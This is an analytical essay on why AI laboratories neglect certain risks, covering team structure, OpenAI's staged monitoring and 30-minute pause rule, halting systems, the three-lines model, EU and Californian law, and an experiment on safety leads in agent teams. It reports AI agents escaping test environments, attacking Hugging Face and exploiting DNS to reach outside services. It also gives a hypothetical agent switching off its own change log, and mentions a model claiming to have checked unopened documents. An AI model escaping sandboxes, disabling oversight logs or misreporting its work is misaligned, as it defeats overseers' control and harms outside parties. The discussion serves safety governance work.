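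They also predicted which topics companies would continue to neglect. One was building deliberately misaligned models to study them, on which they had found a single paper. That prediction looks doubtful now, since Anthropic's job posting for Alignment Science lists this work as a duty. Such models seem unlikely to increase sales, so something other than profit must be directing part of the research.

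Staff accounts are more direct evidence. Daniel Kokotajlo described safety researchers leaving OpenAI one by one in 2024, and Fortune noted that OpenAI had recently hired a chief financial officer and a chief product officer. This shows that OpenAI was becoming more commercial, but not that any particular risk received less attention.

The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), which carries part of a New York Times investigation, reports that two employees emailed top executives months before OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during a test. The employees worried that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing, and the executives answered that the tests had to move quickly so that the models could come out on time. Marcus (2026), in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, reproduces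 a passage in which the employees say that no additional security measures followed.

If this is right, the division of labour did not hide the problem. Employees noticed a monitoring gap and told executives with the authority to close it, who gave the release date as their reason for carrying on. The release date would have been the same if researchers and engineers had shared a team. The newspaper saw the emails, so the exchange itself is hard to doubt. But the employees wrote months before the attack, so they may have had different tests in mind, and the executives may have had reasons other than the deadline.

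凤凰网's *美媒：OpenAI AI失控前已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (2026), a Chinese account of the same investigation, adds that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Dane Stuckey, its chief information security officer, made many of the day-to-day security decisions. So identifiable people were in charge, and at least Brockman presumably had to consider release dates too.

David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports for major launches, resigned in the autumn of 2026 after three and a half years. He criticised the company's method more than its deadlines. OpenAI releases a model, looks for problems and then improves its protections, and Robinson argued in The Atlantic that this "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures" (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'*, 2026). He wants laboratories to run more like nuclear plants (Constantin,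 *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, 2026). OpenAI replied that it continues to improve its safety measures.

Robinson's criticism leads to a different prediction than commercial pressure alone does. If a company learns mainly from failures, a risk will get very little attention before it first causes visible trouble and more soon afterward, even when nobody is in a hurry. OpenAI's sycophancy tests fit this, since the company added them to its launch process only after the GPT-4o update.

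Commercial pressure can't be the whole explanation. The UK AI Security Institute has no product to sell, yet it also had no purpose-built monitor for its hacking tests in July 2026. Companies also sometimes accept large costs once a danger is obvious. By the end of September, OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models and announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, according to the Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网).

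Commercial pressure may also contribute to neglect through the division of labour. A company in a hurry will pay first for the monitoring its customers expect, so it will have engineers on call for the product and nobody on call for the researchers' tests. The division would then be part of the cause, but merging the teams would achieve little unless the company also paid someone to watch the tests.

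### Beliefs about which risks matter

Strauss and colleagues also blame what they call "x-risk" ideology, the view that the most important dangers are unlikely but catastrophic. They argue that this view leads researchers to treat the model itself as the source of danger and to overlook the product around it and the people who use it.

The machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt draws a related contrast between two outlooks. People with an engineering outlook start from existing systems and look for problems that are already serious, or minor ones that are likely to grow. People with a philosophical outlook start from extremely advanced systems and use thought experiments to work out what could go wrong. The two groups make very different predictions about which risks matter. Those firmly committed to the engineering outlook tend to find the philosophical one confused and ungrounded,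 while those firmly committed to the philosophical outlook think most engineering work has little to do with long-term safety.

A researcher who measures sycophancy in a current chatbot has Steinhardt's engineering outlook but not a safety engineering job. Outlooks can still produce a division of labour by influencing which team people apply to, as in the 2025 forum discussion of Anthropic's Safeguards team. If alignment research and safeguards merged, people who disagree would attend the same meetings but might still choose different problems.

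This explanation fits a shortage of work on harms that are real but limited, such as bad financial advice, but it fits the literature as a whole less well. Few of the papers reviewed by Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh were about existential risk, yet hardly any tested systems in the real world. Agent foundations, probably the field closest to the philosophical outlook, had almost vanished from the 2025 papers counted in *Whose Safety?*. People who fear catastrophe may have moved into other kinds of safety research, so the decline of agent foundations doesn't show that they changed their minds.

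The 2026 incidents are even harder to explain this way. An AI agent breaking out of its test environment and attacking strangers is the kind of event that people concerned about catastrophe worry about. If their priorities had determined what companies monitored, hacking tests would have been among the first things to get a live monitor, but companies monitored their ordinary products first.

A related explanation is that AI ethics and AI safety have grown into separate fields. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) compared 1,770 ethics papers with 1,780 safety papers. The ethics papers came from the two main ethics conferences. The safety papers came from the earlier review and from the publications of 35 laboratories and other groups, along with some individual researchers. One of them read every title and abstract and assigned each paper up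 to three categories.

Ethics papers concentrated on discrimination and other harms that people already suffer, while safety papers were mostly about preventing harm from what AI systems can do. In the two authors' lists of risks, emotional over-reliance on AI is an ethics topic and sycophancy is a safety topic. A chatbot that flatters a lonely person who talks to it every night raises both issues. The paper warns that when two fields coexist politely and divide up the problems, issues that belong to both can "fall through the cracks".

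This is also a division of labour, but between subjects. A laboratory could put its researchers and engineers in one room and still have nobody who reads both literatures. But the paper has better evidence of overlap than of neglect. It identifies seven kinds of risk that both fields study, including misuse and poor benchmarks. It also finds that the two fields' language is becoming more alike, though Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh suspect this is partly because researchers now write with the same AI tools.

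### Problems that are easy to measure

Some companies openly treat measurability as a condition for tracking a risk. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reports that most developers monitor two to four kinds of severe risk and most don't explain why they leave out the others. OpenAI and Meta do publish criteria. A risk has to be plausible, measurable, severe and new, and its harm has to be instantaneous or impossible to remedy. Neither company explains which of these criteria the excluded risks fail.

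Emotional reliance on a chatbot could fail the last criterion on this list however well somebody measured it, because it builds up over months and a person can often recover from it. Its absence from a framework would therefore not prove that measurement was the obstacle.

The research literature shows the same preference for problems that are easy to measure. Noise and outliers, the most common topic in the 2025 review, can be studied with standard datasets and a single score. Strauss and colleagues similarly complain that evaluations are limited to what researchers already know how to measure. Ease of measurement also helps explain the GPT-4o launch, where favourable numbers outweighed testers' impressions.

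If risks were neglected mainly because they are hard to measure, they should get attention soon after a usable test exists, however the organisation divides its work. That didn't happen with sycophancy. A method for testing it was published in 2023, but OpenAI was not testing for it before launches in April 2025. Difficulty of measurement doesn't explain the gaps in the 2026 tests either, since it is relatively easy to check whether a sandboxed agent has reached the internet.

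How measurable a risk is also depends partly on how much attention it gets. OpenAI could measure emotional reliance only after its staff had built a test for it. A risk can look unmeasurable for years because nobody has had the job of building a test. In that case, the difficulty of measurement would be a result of nobody owning the risk, as well as a competing explanation for its neglect.

### Who can see the data

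University researchers rarely see how people use a commercial model. Strauss and colleagues explain that companies keep the conversation logs, the incident reports and the data used to adjust their models, while outsiders work from news stories and occasional releases of chats. Strauss and colleagues propose giving approved researchers structured access to the data, with legal protection for companies that provide it.

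If access to data were the main constraint, companies should devote a larger share of their publications to real use than universities do. Overall, they devote a smaller share. Strauss and colleagues attribute this to both access and commercial incentives. Companies have the data but little reason to publish bad news, and universities would publish it but lack the data. This explanation is plausible but harder to test than either factor alone, because it is consistent with a low share from both groups.

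Access matters inside companies as well. In the earlier example of the unopened documents, the researcher who understood the failure couldn't see customer traffic. Data access and the division of labour are nearly the same explanation in this case, because a person's access usually depends on her job. A company could tell them apart by letting its alignment researchers search real traffic while leaving everyone's duties unchanged. If the researchers then found and fixed problems that had gone unnoticed, lack of access would have been the main obstacle. If they found problems and nobody acted, the obstacle would be duties or authority.

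Even an AI company can have only a partial view of how its models are used. Anthropic built a tool called Clio to study conversations without exposing individual users, but as of early 2025 it covered people using Anthropic's own app and not businesses using Claude through the API. Staff may also not read the data they have, as happened with transcripts of Anthropic's 2026 incidents.

### The comparison that would separate the causes

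A good test would compare two laboratories that sell similar models to similar customers on similar schedules and differ only in how they divide the work. In one, researchers hand their findings to a separate engineering organisation, while in the other, the people who study a failure also run the defence against it. For each risk, an investigator would record the number of days between the first sign of it inside the company and the first action to reduce it.

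The investigator then separates the risks that need both kinds of work from those that need only one. Suppose both laboratories take 10 days over risks that need only one kind, but for risks that need both, the first takes 40 days and the second takes 15. The extra delay is 30 days at the first and 5 at the second, so the division would account for about 25 days. If commercial pressure were the cause instead, both laboratories would be slow over the same expensive risks, and the extra delay would be about equal. Including both easy-to-measure and hard-to-measure risks would also test whether difficulty of measurement explains the delay.

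Existing laboratories differ too much in size, in what they sell and in what their staff believe for a comparison between them to show whether the division of labour explains neglect. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is a clear example of a divided laboratory or a merged one.

Similar failures at different companies are limited evidence about whether the division of labour explains neglect. Google, Meta and Anthropic have all disclosed that their models escaped test environments and attacked other systems, according to 凤凰网. If the companies were structured differently, these accidents would make structure look less important and a shared cause, such as underestimating the models, more likely. But the companies may all have separated their test environments from their products in much the same way. A list of disclosed accidents also leaves out any laboratory that caught the problem early, and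 an investigator would want to include such laboratories in the comparison.

Comparing one company before and after a reorganisation avoids some of these difficulties but adds others. OpenAI changed its Preparedness team in the summer of 2026, just after the Hugging Face attack, while the company was preparing to sell shares to the public and senior people were leaving. OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026) records all of these events, although OpenAI denies that it disbanded the team. If OpenAI's handling of risks improved or worsened afterwards, any of these events could be the reason.

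People disagree about what effect the change should have had. Critics feared that spreading the work over several groups would weaken oversight. TNW also set out the opposite case, that warnings sent to a central risk team can be filed and forgotten, and that moving the team's work closer to the engineers may get more of them acted on. Because both predictions were available in advance, almost any outcome could be presented as proof that the division of labour matters.

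Investigators could learn more from companies' existing records of when someone first noticed each problem, which team that person was on, whom they told and when anyone acted. OpenAI's report on its 2026 incident comes closest to providing this information, but it omits which team first noticed the problem.

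## What reorganising teams and naming owners can fix

According to this argument, changing who owns which risks would change which ones get attention. Whether it does depends on how the change affects people's information, skill and authority, since naming a new owner can leave all three unchanged. Laboratories have tried four arrangements, and each tends to improve one of these while weakening another.

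### Four arrangements

A company can put its safety staff under the head of research, as OpenAI did in July 2026. Safety staff then hear about a new model while people are still designing it. The executive above them can change the model's training but also has to get the model finished.

Another option is to spread specialists among the product and research teams. OpenAI did roughly this with its Mission Alignment staff. A spokesperson told Ropek that the staff were doing similar work in their new jobs, but couldn't say exactly where the company had put them. A specialist on a product team learns the product well and hears about changes early. But she may be the only person there with her training, and she may never share what she finds with specialists on other teams.

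Anthropic placed researchers beside the people who operate its safeguards, and expected this to let the researchers directly inform its threat models, meaning its account of who or what could cause harm and how. This brings people who can recognise a strange failure closer to the traffic where it would appear, but gives them no extra power over a model's training or release.

Finally, a company can keep a reviewer who doesn't answer to the people whose work they review. OpenAI has one in its board's Safety and Security Committee, which oversees leadership's decisions about safeguards. Such a reviewer may have plenty of authority but, like NASA's review panels, depend on briefings for information.

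OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, describes a pilot that might help with the briefings. Four outside organisations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) evaluate alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. The protocols cover a secure on-site workspace, discussions with employees, conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. The arrangement could give the assessors information that NASA's reviewers never had, although the right to evaluate does not by itself let them stop anything.

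A company can combine these arrangements, and by late 2026 OpenAI had some version of all four. That makes it hard to tell which of them caused an improvement.

### Early influence or the power to delay

When Mark Chen moved OpenAI's safety teams, he told staff that integrating them with research would give safety work "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches. According to TNW, the reasoning is that safety staff outside research tend to become a final checkpoint, after most of the choices have been made.

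The GPT-4o update is an example of what early influence could do. The testers came in only when the product was finished. A researcher who knew about sycophancy might have raised the problem in a five-minute conversation if they had been present when staff added the thumbs-up reward.

Critics of integration, whose view TNW also reports, think that safety staff inside research have less independence and less leverage to delay or block a release. This can happen without anyone acting in bad faith. Suppose that stopping a test costs $50,000 in lost work, and that letting a real escape continue would do $20 million of damage, mostly to strangers. Stopping is worthwhile if the chance that the alert is real is above 0.25 per cent. A manager who counts only $1 million of that damage will stop the test only if the chance is above 5 per cent. When the chance falls between those thresholds, she will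 decide in good faith to continue a test that someone who counts the whole $20 million would stop.

A reviewer who loses nothing when work stops may make the opposite mistake and stop far too much of it. Staff will then learn to say as little as possible when they brief the reviewer.

There is some evidence that an independent body will use its power. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign site that follows OpenAI's restructuring, quotes testimony by Zico Kolter, who chairs the board committee, that the committee had twice formally requested that models be delayed and had often asked for more data before a final review. The campaigners, who are unlikely to favour OpenAI, accept this as limited evidence that the oversight is working. The evidence would be stronger if the public knew which models the committee delayed and what was fixed during the delays.

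Integration and independence address different failures. Integration should help when nobody who understands a problem is around while it is still easy to fix. It should help much less when the people in charge have heard about the problem and decided to carry on, as with the GPT-4o testers and the employees who emailed OpenAI's executives about monitoring. Several of the best-documented failures at OpenAI are of this second kind, so the critics seem to have the better argument about what OpenAI was missing. Chen may still be right about problems that someone caught before they became incidents, since those rarely make the news.

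### An alert at 2:40 in the morning

In an invented case, a coding agent that a company released three weeks ago is rebuilding a customer's payment database. At 2:40 a.m., a monitor flags that the agent has switched off the log of its own changes. The log was slowing it down, and the customer had asked only that it finish by morning.

| Arrangement | Information | Skill | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
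| Safety under the head of research | The on-call engineer sees the alert, and the training records are in the same department | The engineer can wake a researcher who saw similar behaviour in training | The head of research can order retraining, but it would delay her next model |
| Specialists spread among teams | The coding team's specialist knows the product, but not that the office assistant did the same thing last week | Good if she is on call, poor if she isn't | As much as the product manager allows |
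| Researchers inside the operating team | They see live alerts every day | They recognise the behaviour and can start searching for other cases | They can stop this job, but can't retrain the model or withdraw it |
| Independent reviewer | A report reaches the reviewer days later, written by the people involved | The reviewer may need outside experts | The reviewer can keep the agent off the market, but does nothing at 2:40 |

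Having researchers inside the operating team helps the customer most that night. By the end of the week, the company has to decide whether to withdraw the agent from everyone, and an independent reviewer's power then matters more than where the researchers work. The people who train the next model will mostly determine whether it also switches off logs.

If the company has spread its specialists across teams, it may treat two cases of the same behaviour as unrelated bugs. A shared list of incidents, with someone assigned to read all of it, would fix that without moving anyone between teams.

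All four responses also require a monitor that flags a disabled log. A company that monitors only for malicious users would get no alert at 2:40, however its teams were organised. Someone therefore has to be responsible for deciding what the monitors look for, and none of the four arrangements specifies who.

### OpenAI's thirty-minute rule

A company can also leave its teams where they are and write down who must do what when something goes wrong. OpenAI did this in August 2026, after its models broke into Hugging Face.

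OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes monitoring in stages. Detectors that use little compute check a model's internal activity at every token. They pass anything suspicious to slower automated investigators, which use more compute to check the model's reasoning and actions for signs of unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour or attempts to defeat safeguards. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of the monitoring system flagging a concern.

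If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams, at any hour. If they can't establish conclusively within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive, they are expected to pause the activity. The pause should come at most about an hour after the system flags a serious problem. OpenAI's technical report adds that the people paged may end the experiment, and that the company was working on a way to end tests automatically if nobody responds.

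The rule would probably have changed what happened on 27 June, when the responders worked out what the agents were doing and advised that the test could continue. Understanding an alert is no longer enough to keep a test running. The port sweep was real, so nobody could have shown that the alert was a false positive, and the responders would have had to pause the test. The page would also have gone to researchers.

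That assumes the system would have given the port sweep the highest priority. The June alert came from a conventional security tool, not a monitor of the model's reasoning, and the 30-minute rule applies only to the most severe alerts. Deciding what counts as severe may therefore matter more than the time limit.

It is also unclear which of the three teams decides. If each has the same duty to pause a run, each can wait for the others to act, especially when pausing will annoy a colleague. OpenAI says it is strengthening its AI Safety Incident Response Plan with clearer rules on when to escalate, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve restarting it. It does not publicly name the people with that authority. The restart rule is a sensible addition, given how the 7 July restart turned out.

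In August, OpenAI required the monitoring for training runs and tests in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol used tools. For Astra, it extended the monitoring to all work with tools. The monitoring needs about 20 per cent as much computing power as the work it covers. Someone named as the owner of this risk but not given that computing power would rarely receive an alert, because they could not run the monitoring.

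### Halting and reviewing models by November

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) covers how quickly staff can stop a model once they decide to. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), summarises it in detail. A central system called Control Room can stop a research job's model output within 35 seconds of an order. It acts on the infrastructure that runs the models, so it works even if the researcher didn't build a stop function into the experiment. If Control Room fails, frontier research jobs also stop producing output. When monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, the job stops automatically and security staff are paged.

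A real incident tested OpenAI's response on 20 September. An agent in training exploited a flaw in the handling of DNS, the system that matches internet names to addresses, and sent questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began checking three minutes later. The training job stopped two and a half hours after that. OpenAI then paused training and testing of its most capable models until 1 October and added two independent layers of blocking.

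This was a clear improvement on July, when staff took more than five hours to begin stopping the tests, but it was still about five times as long as the 30-minute rule allows. The alert may not have had the highest priority, staff may have found the job hard to stop, or they may have spent the time deciding. A faster switch would help only if the job was hard to stop. Stopping automatically is a bigger change, because nobody has to make a decision for this one kind of event.

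According to the November account, OpenAI must also review the safety of both the model and its safeguards before the model moves from research to staff use, and again before release. Before staff can use a model outside isolation, OpenAI tests its alignment and how easily monitors can follow what it is doing, partly by replaying records of earlier work with the coding tool Codex. Before releasing its most capable models, it reviews the alerts from internal use. That should make each group more likely to learn of odd behaviour that the previous group saw.

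According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI's investigators also search activity after a model's release for misbehaviour by the model itself, as well as for cyberattacks, biological misuse and attempts to copy the model. Investigating an agent that switches off a customer's log would therefore be part of someone's job. Any employee can propose an incident for public disclosure, and the Safety Advisory Group settles disagreements. This gives staff who aren't the named owner of any risk some influence, but only over what OpenAI publishes.

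Safety cases might also expose missing owners. In September, OpenAI set out early guidelines that covered technical safeguards, operational practices and investigations of misalignment incidents. By November it had introduced safety cases into its process, and it says it will stop training or withhold a release if the evidence is not good enough. If a safety case claims that staff would notice an agent disabling its own log, someone has to supply the evidence, and there won't be any if nobody monitors for it. But this works only if the safety case includes that claim. The people writing it can overlook a risk that has no owner as easily as everyone else did, so someone independent needs to ask what is missing.

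### The three-lines model

Banks and other large companies often divide these duties using the three-lines model, also called three lines of defence. In 2023, Jonas Schuett, an AI governance researcher, proposed that AI companies use it too.

The first line is the people whose work creates the risk, such as researchers and product developers, and their managers. They own the risk and have to control it. The second line is specialists in risk, safety or compliance, who advise, monitor and challenge the first line. The third line is internal audit, which checks whether the other two are doing their jobs. It reports to the board of directors, so managers can't filter what the board hears.

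Schuett argues that the model could help a company find risks that no team covers because each assumes another is responsible. In the case of the coding agent, the product's managers would be responsible for the disabled log, a central safety team would ask whether the managers were looking for such behaviour, and an auditor would later check that the safety team had asked and the managers had answered. Researchers who joined the operating team would be in the first line, so the company would need other people to serve as the independent check, however good those researchers were.

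Under the three lines model, a head of research at OpenAI should own the risks of research but should not be the only person checking on them. Adopting the model doesn't give the people who check the skill they need, though. Second-line staff who don't understand reward hacking will ask for paperwork about it and learn very little. Many banks had all three lines before the 2008 financial crisis, and plenty of them still misjudged their mortgage investments. People in the second line often knew less about the products than the traders did and had less standing in the company.

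METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists accountability, described as an intention to set up internal and external oversight, among the features that laboratories' policies share. Stating that intention is much easier than naming the person who will read the alerts.

### Duties in European and Californian law

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, comes closest to a legal rule about naming owners. Its safety and security chapter includes a commitment for makers of the most capable models, called systemic risk responsibility allocation. Companies that sign agree to define who is responsible for managing systemic risks at every level of the organisation.

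The code distinguishes four responsibilities: overseeing how the company manages risk, owning the risks, supporting and monitoring the owners, and giving assurance that the whole arrangement is adequate. This is close to the three-lines model with the board added. Risk owners also manage the response to serious incidents. Under the code, the company commits to giving the people with these responsibilities suitable staff, money, computing power and access to information, so naming an owner without these resources would not meet the commitment.

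A company is presumed to have assigned responsibilities properly if, among other things, it gives the support and monitoring role to a senior executive who isn't also in charge of research or product development. A company that put all its safety staff under its head of research, and had no other executive to check on risk, would not qualify for this presumption. It could still argue that its arrangement assigns responsibilities properly.

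Signing the code is voluntary, but the duties it covers are law. The EU's AI Act requires makers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce those risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission can enforce them with fines from August 2026. A company can show that it complies by following the code or in some other way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

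The commitment covers systemic risks, which the code explains mainly through four examples: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. If a model claims to have checked a document it never opened, that might count as an early sign of loss of control, or as a bug. The company makes that judgement first, so a risk can go without an owner if nobody there thinks it is systemic.

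California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework that describes, among other things, their internal governance and how they manage catastrophic risks from using their models internally. The law does not prescribe who should hold which role. OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework to comply with both the Californian law and the EU's rules.

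### A safety lead for a team of AI agents

No laboratory has published a count of neglected risks before and after it reorganised or named new owners. The evidence from companies is mostly the two delays that Kolter described and OpenAI's faster response in September. Better monitoring alone could explain the faster response. The only controlled experiment on naming an owner involved AI agents instead of people. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked why a team of agents often behaves less safely than one agent running on the same model.

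One of their tasks was to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500, but a missed case was fatal. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 or less. Meeting both targets was impossible, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. The program had to treat at least 27 of them, which would bring the average cost to $1,445 even if it treated nobody without sepsis. The agents therefore had to decide how much safety to give up.

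Srinivasan and colleagues compared a single agent that worked on a sepsis-detection program with a team in which one agent acted as project manager and divided the work among eight others. The share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team than for the single agent with Claude Mythos Preview, but only about 5 points lower with the older Claude Opus 4.1. Agents in teams were less likely to test the complete program, to notice that it would miss sick patients, or to fix the problem when they did notice. The researchers call this diffusion of responsibility.

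They then tried several remedies. In one, the manager appointed a safety lead, who was responsible for the whole program and could change any file. In another, the manager wrote a document setting out the program's safety requirements. The table shows the estimated gain over an ordinary team across the five models tested, in percentage points of sepsis cases caught. The last column shows the gain remaining after adjusting for whether any agent tested the program, noticed harm and tried to fix it.

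| Configuration | Gain over an ordinary team | Gain after adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 3.9 |
| Group chat | 12.5 | 3.2 |
| Safety lead | 26.4 | 6.4 |
| Safety document | 15.2 | 14.4 |
| Safety lead and document | 31.8 | 12.0 |

Most of the lead's benefit disappears after the adjustment, which suggests that the lead helped mainly by getting someone to test and repair the whole program. The document seems to have helped in a different way, by making agents more cautious about their own parts. The gain from the group chat was small enough that it could be due to chance.

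Telling all eight agents that they were personally responsible for safety did not reliably help. Neither did requiring them to report concerns to the manager, or having them review one another's work, even when reviewers were told to look for safety problems. A safety lead alone gave uneven results on some models, so the most dependable remedy was the lead together with the document. The remedies ranked similarly when the agents built a news recommender, although diffusion of responsibility explained less of the gap there.

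This result agrees with the idea that an owner needs a duty, information and authority, but it doesn't prove that a laboratory should appoint a safety lead. All the agents in a team were copies of one model and had the same skills, so the experiment couldn't test the division between research and engineering, where one person understands a failure and another has access to the system. Giving the lead the job was enough because it already had all the information the others had.

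The lead also had an unusually easy job. It could open and rewrite any part of the program, and no executive overruled it to meet a release date. The other agents had no careers to protect and no reason to resent a colleague who changed their work. The lead's position was therefore very different from that of NASA's safety staff before the loss of Columbia.

The study has weaknesses even as evidence about agents. All five models came from Anthropic, and another Claude model graded the transcripts on whether agents had tested, noticed or fixed anything. The tasks also made safety and cost compete directly, so any remedy that made agents more cautious would raise the safety score. In a laboratory, a more cautious team might just refuse harmless requests more often.

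Srinivasan and colleagues did have one advantage over people who study the laboratories. They could run the same job about 30 times under each arrangement, change only who was responsible, and count the patients missed.
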